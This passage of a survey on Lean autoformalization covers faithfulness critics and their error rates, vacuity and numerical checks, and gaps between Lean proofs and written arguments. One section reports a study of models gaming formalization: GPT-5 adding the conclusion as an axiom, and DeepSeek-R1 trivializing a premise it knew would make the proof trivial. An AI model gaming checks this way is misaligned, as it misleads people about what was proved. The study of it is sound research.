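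| BEq+, an equivalence prover | 12 (6%) | 35 (81%) |
| Shadow theorems | 0 | 3 (7%) |

BEq+ could accept unfaithful statements because it checked only the final theorem and ignored the accompanying auxiliary definitions. The panel rejected nearly everything here, but on 90 translations of easier undergraduate exercises it accepted 10 of 18 unfaithful statements and rejected only 8 of 72 faithful ones. The sample of 18 unfaithful statements is small, but the reversal suggests that a critic's error rates on one kind of mathematics do not predict its error rates on another well.

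A *numerical check* suits identities and inequalities. Software converts both sides of the Lean statement into ordinary numerical code, samples points from the stated domain and compares the values. This catches wrong signs and constants. It misses a statement whose domain is too small, because the formula holds at every point the software can sample. It also does not work for definitions, limits or infinite sums.

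Finally, a *vacuity check* looks for vacuous theorems. Mei and Douglas replace the conclusion of a proved theorem with `VacQ`, an arbitrary proposition, and test whether the old proof still compiles. For the mistyped version of Fermat's Last Theorem in the previous section, it does:

```
theorem fermat_typo (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a < 0) (hn : n ≥ 3) : VacQ :=
  absurd ha (Nat.not_lt_zero a)
```

A proof that works for any conclusion almost certainly relies on contradictory hypotheses. Checking for this requires a finished proof, so it cannot screen statements before they are proved.

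The project developed this check after a mistake about the Fresnel integral, a function in the library. The source lists the function's zeros in one quadrant of the complex plane in order of absolute value, but the Lean statement ordered them by real part. The zeros can't all be listed in that order, because some have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first. The hypotheses were therefore contradictory, and the proof compiled. Only the vacuity check flagged the statement. Back-translation and all the rival methods in the study accepted it, even though the difference between "absolute value" and "real part" was visible in the text.

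### The trade-off between the two errors

Mei and Douglas combined direct comparison, back-translation, numerical checks and vacuity checks into one method that flags a statement if any component objects. They compared it with single critics on two sets of statements with usable labels. The first set has 471 statements about special functions from their own project. The second has 367 statements from ProofNet, with labels from the audit by An and colleagues. Their main table reports the accepted-error rate, but its counts also give the false acceptance and false rejection rates:

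| Check | Special functions: incorrect accepted (of 289) | Special functions: correct flagged (of 182) | ProofNet: incorrect accepted (of 204) | ProofNet: correct flagged (of 163) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 72 (24.9%) | 22 (12.1%) | 44 (21.6%) | 1 (0.6%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 (9.7%) | 32 (17.6%) | 26 (12.7%) | 13 (8.0%) |
| LeanScorer | 10 (3.5%) | 99 (54.4%) | 17 (8.3%) | 45 (27.6%) |
| Combined checks | 5 (1.7%) | 82 (45.1%) | 14 (6.9%) | 24 (14.7%) |

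LeanScorer, which breaks a statement into components and has a language model judge each one, makes both false acceptances and false rejections more often than the combined checks do, in both sets. Among the other three methods, those with fewer false acceptances always have more false rejections. This is expected when a method flags whatever any of its parts flags, because adding a part can only shrink the set of accepted statements.

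Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how flagged statements are handled. Mei and Douglas consider false alarms acceptable because AI agents sort the flags and leave only the hard cases to people. GPT-5.5 alone has higher balanced accuracy on the special functions (0.86 against 0.77), and the two are nearly tied on ProofNet.

The accepted-error rate, the share of accepted statements that are incorrect, also depends on the translator's accuracy. In the special-function set, 61% of the statements are incorrect, and the accepted-error rate is 15.7% for GPT-5.5 and 4.8% for the combined checks. If the translator got 90% of its statements right, the same false-acceptance and false-rejection rates would give accepted-error rates of 1.3% and 0.3%. Compared with GPT-5.5 alone, the combined checks would then remove about one more incorrect statement from every hundred accepted, but would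 flag 45% of the correct statements instead of 18%.

The 1.7% figure probably understates how often the combined checks miss errors, because the incorrect statements include 100 entries from the project's own error log, and the numerical or vacuity check had originally found 76 of those errors. The published breakdown roughly separates these entries from the rest. On the 184 incorrect items that were deliberate alterations, older mistakes or misprints, the combined checks missed 5 and GPT-5.5 missed 8. On the other 105, nearly all from the error log, the combined checks missed none and GPT-5.5 missed 20. Most of the measured advantage therefore comes from errors of a kind that the method had already caught.

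The false rejections may partly reflect inconsistency. Of the 182 correct statements, 175 had already received the project's "verified" stamp or were copies of such statements with renamed variables. The combined checks still flagged 75 of the 175. They flagged 12 of 40 library statements but 15 of the 40 renamed copies, although renaming a variable cannot change a theorem's meaning.

When Mei and Douglas gave GPT-5.5 statements in batches of 16, the price fell from 3.6 cents to 1.3 cents per statement, but the number of incorrect special-function statements it accepted rose from 28 to 45.

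### Better translators make rejections less informative

Zhang and colleagues gave 227 statements from four university textbooks to a translation agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent's Lean code compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed the two-judge test.

Most of that gap is real. Three reviewers read all 67 compiling outputs that the judges had rejected, and the majority found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. An expert confirmed that 67 of 70 accepted outputs were faithful. These audits imply that the judges accepted about 9% of the agent's unfaithful statements and rejected about 9% of its faithful ones.

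Lean's error messages account for much of the gap. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. With error messages as its only tool, it produced 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but that the judges rejected rose from 9 to 76. A model that repairs code until it compiles will sometimes change the theorem, so the critic has more unfaithful statements to catch.

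The paper's main figure for the judges' reliability is their 91.5% agreement with the human majority on 59 outputs from the prover Aristotle. Six of the 59 did not compile and were automatically counted as unfaithful. Among the 53 that compiled, the reviewers found only six unfaithful statements, and the judges accepted two of them. Six unfaithful statements are too few to estimate the false acceptance rate precisely, even though overall agreement was high.

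In October 2026 the researchers had two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, translate the same textbook statements, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. GPT-5.2 accepted each model's translations of 83% of the statements and rejected 54 compiling outputs across both models. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the rejections with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked its reviews. They attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors, 32 to mistakes by GPT-5.2, 11 to textbook statements that were false, ambiguous or missing context, and 7 to both a GPT-5.2 mistake and a flawed textbook statement.

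One objection is that Opus 5.5 reviewed some of its own translations. In a test on 69 older rejections with human labels, it also missed 10 of the 57 outputs that the human majority had judged unfaithful. If it misses real errors at the same rate among the newer models' outputs, the true count is about 5 rather than 4, which barely changes the result.

GPT-5.2 did not need to get any worse for this to happen. Let e be the share of compiling statements that are unfaithful, m the judge's false acceptance rate and f its false rejection rate. Then:

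share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

Suppose a critic accepts 10% of unfaithful statements and rejects 10% of faithful ones. If the translator gets 30% of its statements wrong, 79% of the critic's rejections are correct. If the translator gets only 1% wrong, 8% are correct, because there are few real errors to find and the critic still rejects 10% of the faithful statements. A team that used its old critic's rejections to measure this better translator would mostly be counting the critic's mistakes.

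### What the Lean certificates prove

Part of the case against GPT-5.2 does not depend on trusting the reviewers. For 15 of the 54 rejections, Zhang and colleagues have a Lean proof that bears on the verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the proofs, but a fixed checker decided whether they counted. It inserted the original statements word for word, allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, and required each direction of an equivalence to use its hypothesis. The proofs are of three types, and some rejections have more than one:

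| What Lean proved | Rejections | What this shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is equivalent to the other model's statement, which GPT-5.2 accepted | 9 | GPT-5.2's verdicts are inconsistent | Which verdict is wrong |
| A reason that GPT-5.2 gave is false | 4 | The stated objection is a mistake | Whether the statement is faithful |
| The statement is equivalent to one that human reviewers accepted | 4 | GPT-5.2 disagrees with the human label | Whether the label is right |

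In one of the nine inconsistent pairs, the two statements were identical character for character, but GPT-5.2 scored one 10 and the other 2. One false reason concerned an exercise about the permutation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. GPT-6 Astra wrote the permutation as a product of two swaps, and GPT-5.2 objected that the product was the inverse of the intended permutation. Lean's `decide` tactic computed the product and confirmed that Astra's version was correct.

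None of these proofs shows that a Lean statement matches the English. For the other 35 rejections that the review did not class as translation errors, the only evidence is the judgment of two language models.

Chance explains some of the false rejections but not most of them. When GPT-5.2 graded each of the 50 rejected outputs five more times, 37 stayed rejected. Adding the relevant Mathlib definitions to the prompt did not help. Of 16 rejected statements that human reviewers had judged faithful, GPT-5.2 accepted the same 8 with and without the definitions.

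### When Lean and the critic disagree

*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares a critic, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B, with evidence from Lean on 1,527 labelled statements. Their tool searches for a counterexample to each statement and for a contradiction among its hypotheses.

The tool found a counterexample or a contradiction in 47 statements. The critic flagged 40 of them and missed the other seven, and Lean's evidence was right in all seven cases. Human annotators had labeled five of the seven unfaithful and wrongly labeled the other two faithful. Those two statements translate the same exercise from Ireland and Rosen's number theory textbook, and both are false when n = 0, a case that the reference formalization excludes.

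The critic is still needed. Lean's evidence covers only about 5% of the unfaithful statements, because most of them are true and consistent but about the wrong thing, while the critic flagged 87% of the unfaithful statements. When the researchers let Lean's evidence override the critic, seven verdicts changed and accuracy rose from 84.5% to 84.7%. The gain is small, but the evidence is easy to collect and, when available, almost never wrong.

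The critic did much worse on harder mathematics. On exercises from ProofNet, 90.5% of its flags were correct by the human labels. On 143 graduate-level statements from Zhang and colleagues' human audit, only 40 of its 78 flags (51%) were correct. The mix of statements in the sample cannot explain this result, because the critic wrongly flagged 38 of at most 103 faithful statements, a false rejection rate of at least about 37%.

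Stronger critics also have trouble at this level. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) includes a test built from 200 translated definitions and statements from graduate textbooks. CriticLean-32B, a model trained to judge Lean translations, scored 83% and 86% on two tests with easier mathematics, but 80% on the graduate-level definitions and 75% on the statements. GPT-5.2, given a prompt that included examples from the same collection of textbooks, scored 86% on the definitions and 80% on the statements. These are overall accuracies, so we can't tell from them whether false acceptance or false rejection was more common.

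Patel and colleagues used CriticLean-32B to score translators on their full benchmark because GPT-5.2 was too expensive. They report that the best system translates 9.8% of theorem statements correctly, but CriticLean-32B misjudged one statement in four on their own test, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower.

### The reference labels

Every error rate in this section depends on labels that are assumed to be correct but are often unreliable. On the rejected outputs that Zhang and colleagues gave to human reviewers, any two reviewers agreed only 70–75% of the time. One theorem states that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks the same, but it is false because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the hypotheses without containing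 the identity. Three reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2, while GPT-5.2 gave it 6 and Gemini gave it 10.

Majority voting does not remove the problem. Lean checks showed that the human majority had accepted at least three unfaithful statements. One omitted the hypothesis a ≤ b and is false without it. Another gave a group the same structure as the integers modulo 2p under multiplication, which is impossible because 0 has no inverse.

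Some labels come from a language model instead of people. Mei and Douglas also tested their method on 351 statements from Zhang and colleagues' released data, where "correct" means that GPT-5.2 gave the translation at least 9 out of 10. A critic's error rate on that set measures its disagreement with GPT-5.2, an older critic. The combined checks flagged 38% of the 245 statements labeled correct. Experts then reviewed the flags and found 61 defects among those statements, leaving 35 false alarms.

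How far this lowers the false rejection rate depends on what the check is for, because 43 of the 61 defects were in the written source. One source claims that, for any function f analytic on the closed unit disk and nonzero at 0, a single constant C satisfies a certain bound on its Taylor polynomials at every order. The function eᶻ is a counterexample, because at order 1 the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails for small enough z. The Lean statement faithfully repeats the false claim. Only the numerical check flagged it, and that check tests whether a statement is true, not whether it is faithful. The corrected false rejection rate is about 33% if the aim is to find unfaithful translations, since flags like this one are then false alarms, and about 19% if the aim is to build a library of true theorems, where they are correct.

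The experts examined the statements that the method had flagged, but did not give the same scrutiny to the 151 that it accepted in agreement with the "correct" label. The review of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 was similarly limited to outputs that GPT-5.2 had rejected. Such reviews can reveal wrong rejections, but not unfaithful statements that both the critic and the label missed. The actual false acceptance rates could therefore be higher than the published counts suggest.

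## When the theorem is verified but the written argument is not

A valid formal proof of a faithful statement establishes the theorem, but the written proof beside it can still be wrong. Here is a bad written proof that 2x ≤ x² + 1 for every real number x:

> Every real number x satisfies x ≤ x² and x ≤ 1. Adding these two inequalities gives 2x ≤ x² + 1.

The first inequality fails at x = 1/2 and the second at x = 2. The conclusion is true all the same, and Lean accepts this proof of it:

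```
theorem two_mul_le (x : ℝ) : 2 * x ≤ x^2 + 1 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 1)]
```

The proof starts from (x − 1)² ≥ 0 and expands the square to get x² − 2x + 1 ≥ 0. It uses neither of the written inequalities.

If the question was whether the theorem is true, Lean's acceptance is correct. If the question was whether the written argument is valid, the same acceptance is a false acceptance. A pipeline that formalizes the individual steps can answer the second question, because Lean can refute the first step:

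```
example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x ≤ x^2 := by
  intro h
  have h' := h (1/2)
  norm_num at h'
```

A prover's measured error rate can depend heavily on whether it is judged as a check on theorems or on written arguments. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 written proofs of true theorems include 60 valid and 40 flawed ones, and that a prover ignores the text and proves 80% of the theorems in each group. As a check on theorems, it makes no false acceptances, because all the theorems are true. As a check on arguments, it accepts 48 valid ones and 32 flawed ones, so its false acceptance rate is 80% and its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

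### Two kinds of autoformalization

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the first, someone has already translated the theorem faithfully, and an AI system turns the written proof into a Lean proof. The system succeeds if Lean accepts the result without `sorry` or extra axioms. In the second, the system must translate the whole text, including every definition, lemma and proof, without changing its mathematical content.

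Success at the first task does not show that the written proof is correct. The system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, using the written proof only as a guide. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation will never compile, so the system has to depart from the text to succeed.

The paper demonstrates this with GPT-6 Astra and the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative for x ≥ −1. The written proof factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because this product is −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct roots. In a second example, the written proof was correct, but the model replaced it with a different correct proof. The written proof showed that the trace of A² is nonnegative for a symmetric matrix A by changing to a basis in which A is diagonal. The Lean proof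 skipped the change of basis and wrote the trace as the sum of the squares of A's entries.

These examples prove the paper's basic point that acceptance by Lean does not certify the accompanying text. The abstract makes the stronger claim that the process "may offer no confidence" in the written argument. That is true if the prover would have succeeded equally often without a valid argument, as in the invented example above. But suppose 20 of the 40 flawed arguments had been for false theorems. The prover would then accept 48 valid arguments and 16 flawed ones, so 75% of the accepted arguments would be valid, compared with 60% originally. Proving the theorem is some evidence for the argument because it rules out arguments with false conclusions.

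### OpenAI's two Navier–Stokes proofs

The paper's main case is one of the most famous AI results. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth external force, can reach unbounded speed in finite time. A large group of AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then formalized and verified it in Lean in another 17 hours.

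OpenAI's Lean repository contains formalizations of the *results* in the company's papers, according to its description as quoted by Bastounis and colleagues. That is narrower than the press coverage, which made it easy to assume that Lean had checked the written proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called the code a formalization of the argument, and Scientific American reported that certification in Lean all but guaranteed the proof's correctness.

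Bastounis and colleagues document two places where the written and formal proofs differ. The first is a lemma about an operator N, which differentiates a function in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the solution φ of Nφ = F and its first m derivatives in terms of the derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem is weaker than the written version because it requires m + 5 derivatives of F instead of m + 4.

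The difference comes from how each proof adds up a series. Both proofs break F into waves of different frequencies k. Each derivative of F makes the bound on a high-frequency wave smaller by a factor of about |k|, while solving for φ can make it larger by about the same factor. With m + 4 derivatives, the terms shrink like 1/|k|³, which is fast enough for the sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies to be finite. The Lean proof relies on an auxiliary result that makes the terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which takes one more derivative.

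This mismatch does not reveal a mistake in the written proof, because the calculation there gives the stated result, given the bound on the effect of solving for φ. But Lean has not checked that result, so a mathematician who wanted to use the four-derivative version elsewhere could not cite the Lean code for it.

The second mismatch is in a step towards showing that two solutions of the equations are the same. The written proof bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the solutions. Lean's bound also involves the gradient of that difference, and the written bound does not follow from it. The written proof cites a published theorem about certain integral operators, while the Lean proof combines an easier fact about the same operators with an inequality that introduces the gradient. This route avoids formalizing the harder result, which suits a system whose only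 goal is to make Lean accept the theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Based on a preliminary look, they also predict that OpenAI's proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, contains substantial mismatches.

In their paper, GPT-6 Astra also identified each mismatch in just over three minutes, which Lean can't do. However, the prompts named the lemma or equation and said that the researchers were already concerned about it. We therefore can't infer from these examples how often the model would find such a mismatch without that hint, or how often it would report one that wasn't there.

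If the final Lean statement is faithful, the theorem stands even if every intermediate lemma differs from the text, and Bastounis and colleagues agree. A separate dispute is whether OpenAI solved the right problem. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. A perfect match between the written and Lean proofs would not settle this dispute, because it is about which theorem matters.

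### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They imagine a textbook that defines N₀, for a given polynomial p, as the least natural number n for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(N₀ + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but the passage makes sense only if N₀ exists. N₀ does not exist for the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. A translator who defines N₀ with Lean's `sInf` can miss this, because `sInf` returns 0 when no number qualifies. Lean then accepts the identity with r = 1, even though the book has not defined r.

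A faithful translator would have to know whether N₀ exists. The paper proves that, for k ≥ 9, no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial. The proof uses a known way to encode computer programs as polynomial equations, so that a program halts on input n exactly when the corresponding equation has a solution. N₀ then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

This is harder than the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem in general. Even a device that could solve it would not be enough, because it could only test one input at a time, and if the program halted on all of them, the search would never end. The researchers get questions of unlimited difficulty by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition. This is what they mean when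 they call faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem applies to a translator that must always either give a faithful translation or declare that none exists. A translator that may also answer "undecided" can avoid every mistake of this kind by translating the passage only after proving that N₀ exists. The theorem therefore implies that such a translator cannot have full coverage, but not that it must have some minimum false acceptance rate.

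The translator can also avoid deciding whether such an n exists by making existence part of the claim: "there is a least n with this property, and the identity holds for r = 1/(n + 1)." If no such n exists, the statement is false and nobody can prove it. That is the right result, because a faithful translation of a wrong claim should also be wrong. The difficulty then moves from translating the statement to proving it.

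A worst-case result also doesn't show how often translators fail on ordinary texts, which has to be measured. The halting problem has no general solution, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs halt. Similarly, few textbooks contain worst-case definitions, such as a number defined by the unsolvability of an arbitrary equation in ten variables.

The paper describes one practical failure. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but a Lean user who looked through them could not find one without a fatal error. One reader's account of one book does not give an error rate for the project, but it is better evidence of present difficulties than the theorem is.

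Autoformalizing a written argument is also harder than autoformalizing only its theorem because there are more statements to translate. Certifying a theorem requires one faithful statement, along with its definitions, and certifying a 50-step argument requires 50 more. If a translator got each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 50 right only about 36% of the time.

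### Do models change the premises to get a proof?

A system that has to get Lean to accept something could also change the assumptions. This is worse than changing the argument, because the theorem is then not the intended one. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this on 303 logic problems, each with premises in English and a conclusion to prove or disprove. The models had to write the premises as Lean axioms themselves, with no library to constrain them.

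The researchers counted an unfaithful translation as "gaming", regardless of intent, if it let a proof compile that would not have compiled with a faithful translation. They looked for wrong answers backed by code that compiled, problems where a model proved both the conclusion and its negation, and changes to axioms that the model had been told to leave alone. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, then judged whether the suspicious translations were faithful.

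In the one-stage version, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, depending on the model and the prompt. When the models could choose their answer freely, 94–98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct, and they often answered "uncertain" instead of forcing a proof. The researchers found no evidence of systematic gaming, even when prompts told the model which answer to prove and, in some cases, hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

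The hint may have had some effect. The judge found unfaithful translations in 17 of 49 wrong answers with the hint and in 12 of 75 without it. It classed the other 95 translations as faithful. But if Lean derives an answer from faithful axioms, that answer follows from the premises. Many of these 95 wrong answers therefore probably result from faulty answer keys, ambiguous questions or unfaithful translations that the judge missed. The researchers found seven problems whose premises contradicted each other.

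The two-stage version was meant to be safer. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, and then had to prove the theorem without changing them. Only 70–91% of the definite answers were correct, and the two models failed in different ways:

| Model | Typical failure in the two-stage version | Does comparing the stages reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Adds an axiom in the second stage | Yes |
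| DeepSeek-R1 | Mistranslates a premise in the first stage | No |

GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, and in 59 of them the new axiom was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. The design may have encouraged it, since the second-stage prompt asked for a complete proof and the model could no longer correct its translation. A program can catch these additions by comparing the two files.

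DeepSeek-R1's failures are harder to detect. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The intended solution needs another rule connecting Tokyo to those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as a claim about the Olympics, identical to the conclusion, and the judge missed the change. DeepSeek-R1 had already written in its reasoning that this translation would make the theorem trivial.

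The study by Kim and colleagues suggests that blatant gaming is rare in one-stage generation with these two models, but it can't rule out subtler mistranslations. In a manual check of 50 cases, they found six errors that the judge had missed, and an unfaithful translation that happens to give the right answer raises none of the three warning signs.

### When the argument matters

Someone who only needs to know that a result is true can ignore the written argument. Langley's *We have proof automation now* (2026) says that for verified software, in theory, all that matters once the statement is right is that a proof exists. The same applies to a researcher who wants to confirm a theorem before publication. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) describes such a case, in which the theorems already had pen-and-paper proofs. Some mathematicians now prove a theorem in Lean before they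 have a readable argument. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, describes Lean as a kind of time-stamp in the Navier–Stokes race, a way to claim a result before writing it up properly.

A teacher needs to know whether a student's reasoning is right, and a pipeline that silently repairs the reasoning, as LeanSide's did, hides the student's errors. Training an AI model to reason in prose raises the same problem. If the model gets a reward whenever a separate prover can prove the theorem, it gets the same reward for a bad argument as for a good one. With the hypothetical prover from the start of this section, 32 of the 40 flawed arguments would receive the reward.

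The argument also matters to anyone who wants to learn from it. Bastounis and colleagues point out that mathematicians care about the Riemann hypothesis partly because they hope to reuse the ideas in its proof. They could learn a method that does not work from a flawed written proof, even if a valid Lean proof accompanies it. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman adds that people build mathematical intuition by trying to refute a claim and seeing why they fail. He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as essentially an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument himself.

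## Valid arguments that a proof checker does not accept

The formal pipeline can also fail to accept a valid argument. The kernel rarely causes this, because it accepts any complete and valid formal proof if it has enough memory. Most false rejections happen earlier, when the pipeline fails to produce such a proof.

### Where the pipeline fails

If a definition is missing, the translator has to write it before it can state the claim. A missing lemma is less serious, since the prover can try to prove it, but this makes the task longer. LeanSide, the feedback system for linear algebra students, had the problem of missing lemmas on a small scale. It uses weaker models to respond quickly and gives them a prepared library of lemmas for each exercise. Guo and colleagues found that the prover sometimes failed on a valid step because the student had used an unusual method that the library did not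 cover.

Ambiguous text can cause a valid argument to be rejected even when the library contains everything the argument needs. Some students wrote P = UΣV, a standard matrix factorization, without defining U, Σ and V. A human reader knows that they are matrices, but LeanSide could translate them as real numbers. A later step that mentioned the transpose of U would then fail to elaborate, because real numbers have no transpose.

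The translation must then compile, and whether it does can depend on trivial details of wording. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) applied 60 fixed rewriting rules to theorem statements and had seven models translate the original and reworded versions. One exercise was to prove that "if |G| = 132 then G is not simple". OpenAI's o1 translated this correctly using Mathlib's `IsSimpleGroup`. For the reworded version, "|G| = 132 implies G is not simple", o1 wrote `SimpleGroup`, which does not exist in Mathlib.

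Rewording changed which translations compiled but barely changed how many. On undergraduate exercises, o4-mini's translations compiled for 12.3% of the original wordings and 12.0% of the new ones, but both versions compiled in only 6.8% of cases. Trying both wordings would have produced at least one compiling translation in 17.5% of cases. These rates are low by current standards. In the textbook study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 reached 89% with access to Lean's error messages.

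A translation can also compile and be impossible to prove. Another of the exercises asks for a proof that, for n > 1, the integers modulo n do not form a group under multiplication. OpenAI's o3 produced the first statement below when the exercise began "Prove that" and the second when it began "We show that":

```
theorem prove_that (n : ℕ) (h : 1 < n) :
    ¬ Nonempty (Group (ZMod n)) := by sorry

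theorem we_show_that (n : ℕ) (h : 1 < n) :
    ∃ a : ZMod n, ∀ b, a * b ≠ 1 := by sorry
```

Feng and colleagues count the first as correct, because it is equivalent to the benchmark's reference version, and the second as too weak. But the first statement is false. It claims that no operation at all makes the integers modulo n into a group, and addition does. The second is true, since 0 has no multiplicative inverse, and that is exactly why the integers modulo n fail to be a group under multiplication. A valid written proof of the exercise would have no chance with the first translation. (A faithful translation may not reach the prover either, if a critic wrongly rejects it first.)

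Even with a good translation, a step may be too large for the prover. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an argument "by symmetry", which a human reader accepts at once but which can need a long formal proof. Lean can require a great deal of detail. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller supporting lemmas, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

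A valid step can also go unproved because the search for a proof runs out of time or attempts. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) translated individual steps of AI-written solutions into 30,809 Lean statements and gave a prover up to 16 attempts at each. It proved 81% of them, and still more than 80% when limited to 8 attempts, so more attempts by the same prover would probably have added little. Some of the unproved statements were false, because the solutions and the translations both contained mistakes.

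### The false rejection rate for student proofs

LeanSide provides some of the best data on false rejection because experts labelled every proof and every step. Guo and colleagues analysed 23 sessions in which students from an advanced undergraduate course wrote, submitted and revised proofs. Of the 137 proofs submitted, the experts found 56 fully correct, 57 with at least one wrong step, and 24 with only correct steps but an incomplete argument.

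LeanSide accepted 41 of the 56 correct proofs. It marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so its false rejection rate was 27%. The rate for individual steps was much lower:

| | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 1,038 | 117 |
| Translated unfaithfully | 18 (2%) | 22 (19%) |
| Translated faithfully | 1,020 | 95 |
| Translated faithfully and marked wrong | 40 (4%) | 94 (99%) |

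The experts judged steps by the course's grading rubric, so some steps that they counted as wrong may have been mathematically valid.

A small error rate per step can become a large one per proof. If LeanSide rejects each correct step with probability 4%, independently of the others, the chance that it rejects at least one step in an eight-step proof is

1 − 0.96⁸ ≈ 28%.

The students' proofs averaged about 8.5 steps. The comparable observed rate is 11 out of 56, or 20%. This excludes the four "incomplete" proofs because LeanSide had verified all their steps. They failed later, when the software combined the steps or counted how many key lemmas the prover had needed to add.

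The difference between 20% and 28% could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 56 is about 11% to 32%. But there is also good reason to expect a lower observed rate, because rejections are unlikely to be independent. A student who uses an unusual method or forgets to declare a matrix may have several steps rejected in the same proof, so the same number of rejected steps affects fewer proofs.

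Longer arguments require a much lower rate of false rejection per step. If a pipeline rejects 4% of correct steps and the errors are independent, it will reject 87% of correct 50-step proofs. To reject fewer than 5% of those proofs, it would have to reject only about one correct step in a thousand.

The table is weaker evidence about false acceptance than it seems. Only one of the 95 faithfully translated wrong steps passed, and it passed because LeanSide misclassified it as a restatement of a known fact, which it does not verify. But the other 22 wrong steps were translated unfaithfully, and those are the ones LeanSide was most likely to accept by mistake. In 12 of them, the translator had corrected the student's mistake. Guo and colleagues left unfaithful steps out of their accuracy figures and do not report how many of the 22 passed, so LeanSide's false acceptance rate for all wrong steps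 could be anywhere between 1% and 20%.

### Rejected or undecided

Undecided arguments count towards the false rejection rate like rejected ones, but the difference matters to the reader of the verdict. Some LeanSide users listed every textbook fact that might help with a proof. If a correct fact was irrelevant to the expected solutions, the lemma library often did not cover it, so LeanSide marked it as unverified. This misled students into thinking the fact was false.

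LeanTutor, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, attributed errors to the student even more readily. It translated a proof step by step and treated every compiler error as the student's mistake, unless Lean reported only that goals remained to be proved. But in tests with the small model GPT-4o mini, the best setup correctly translated only 27% of correct proofs. The researchers acknowledge that a bad translation could equally cause an error message.

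A pipeline should report a rejection only when it has evidence against the argument itself:

| Outcome | Sensible verdict |
|---|---|
| The library lacks a definition | Undecided |
| The code uses a name that does not exist | Undecided |
| The text itself multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes | Rejected |
| The statement compiles, but the prover finds no proof | Undecided |
| Lean proves the negation of a faithful translation | Rejected |

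The incompatible matrices are the hardest case to recognize. Any faithful translation of that text will fail to compile because the text itself contains a mistake. But Lean can print a similar message when the translator has chosen the wrong type for an undeclared variable, as with U, Σ and V above, so a person or another program has to check whether the mismatch is in the text.

A failed check can be evidence of an error even when the step is treated as "undecided". LeanSide marked 134 of its faithfully translated steps as wrong, and 94 of those (70%) were wrong, compared with 9% of all faithfully translated steps. A failed check was therefore a good reason to look at a step again. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same pipeline fails on valid work of the same kind. If LeanSide had failed on 40% of correct steps instead of 4%, only 19% of the steps it marked as wrong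 would have been wrong.

Liu and colleagues use this partial information. Their system, Safe, assigns each step one of four states: it needs no verification, its translation failed, Lean accepted a proof, or its translation compiled but the prover failed. A small neural network then estimates from the sequence of states whether the final answer is right.

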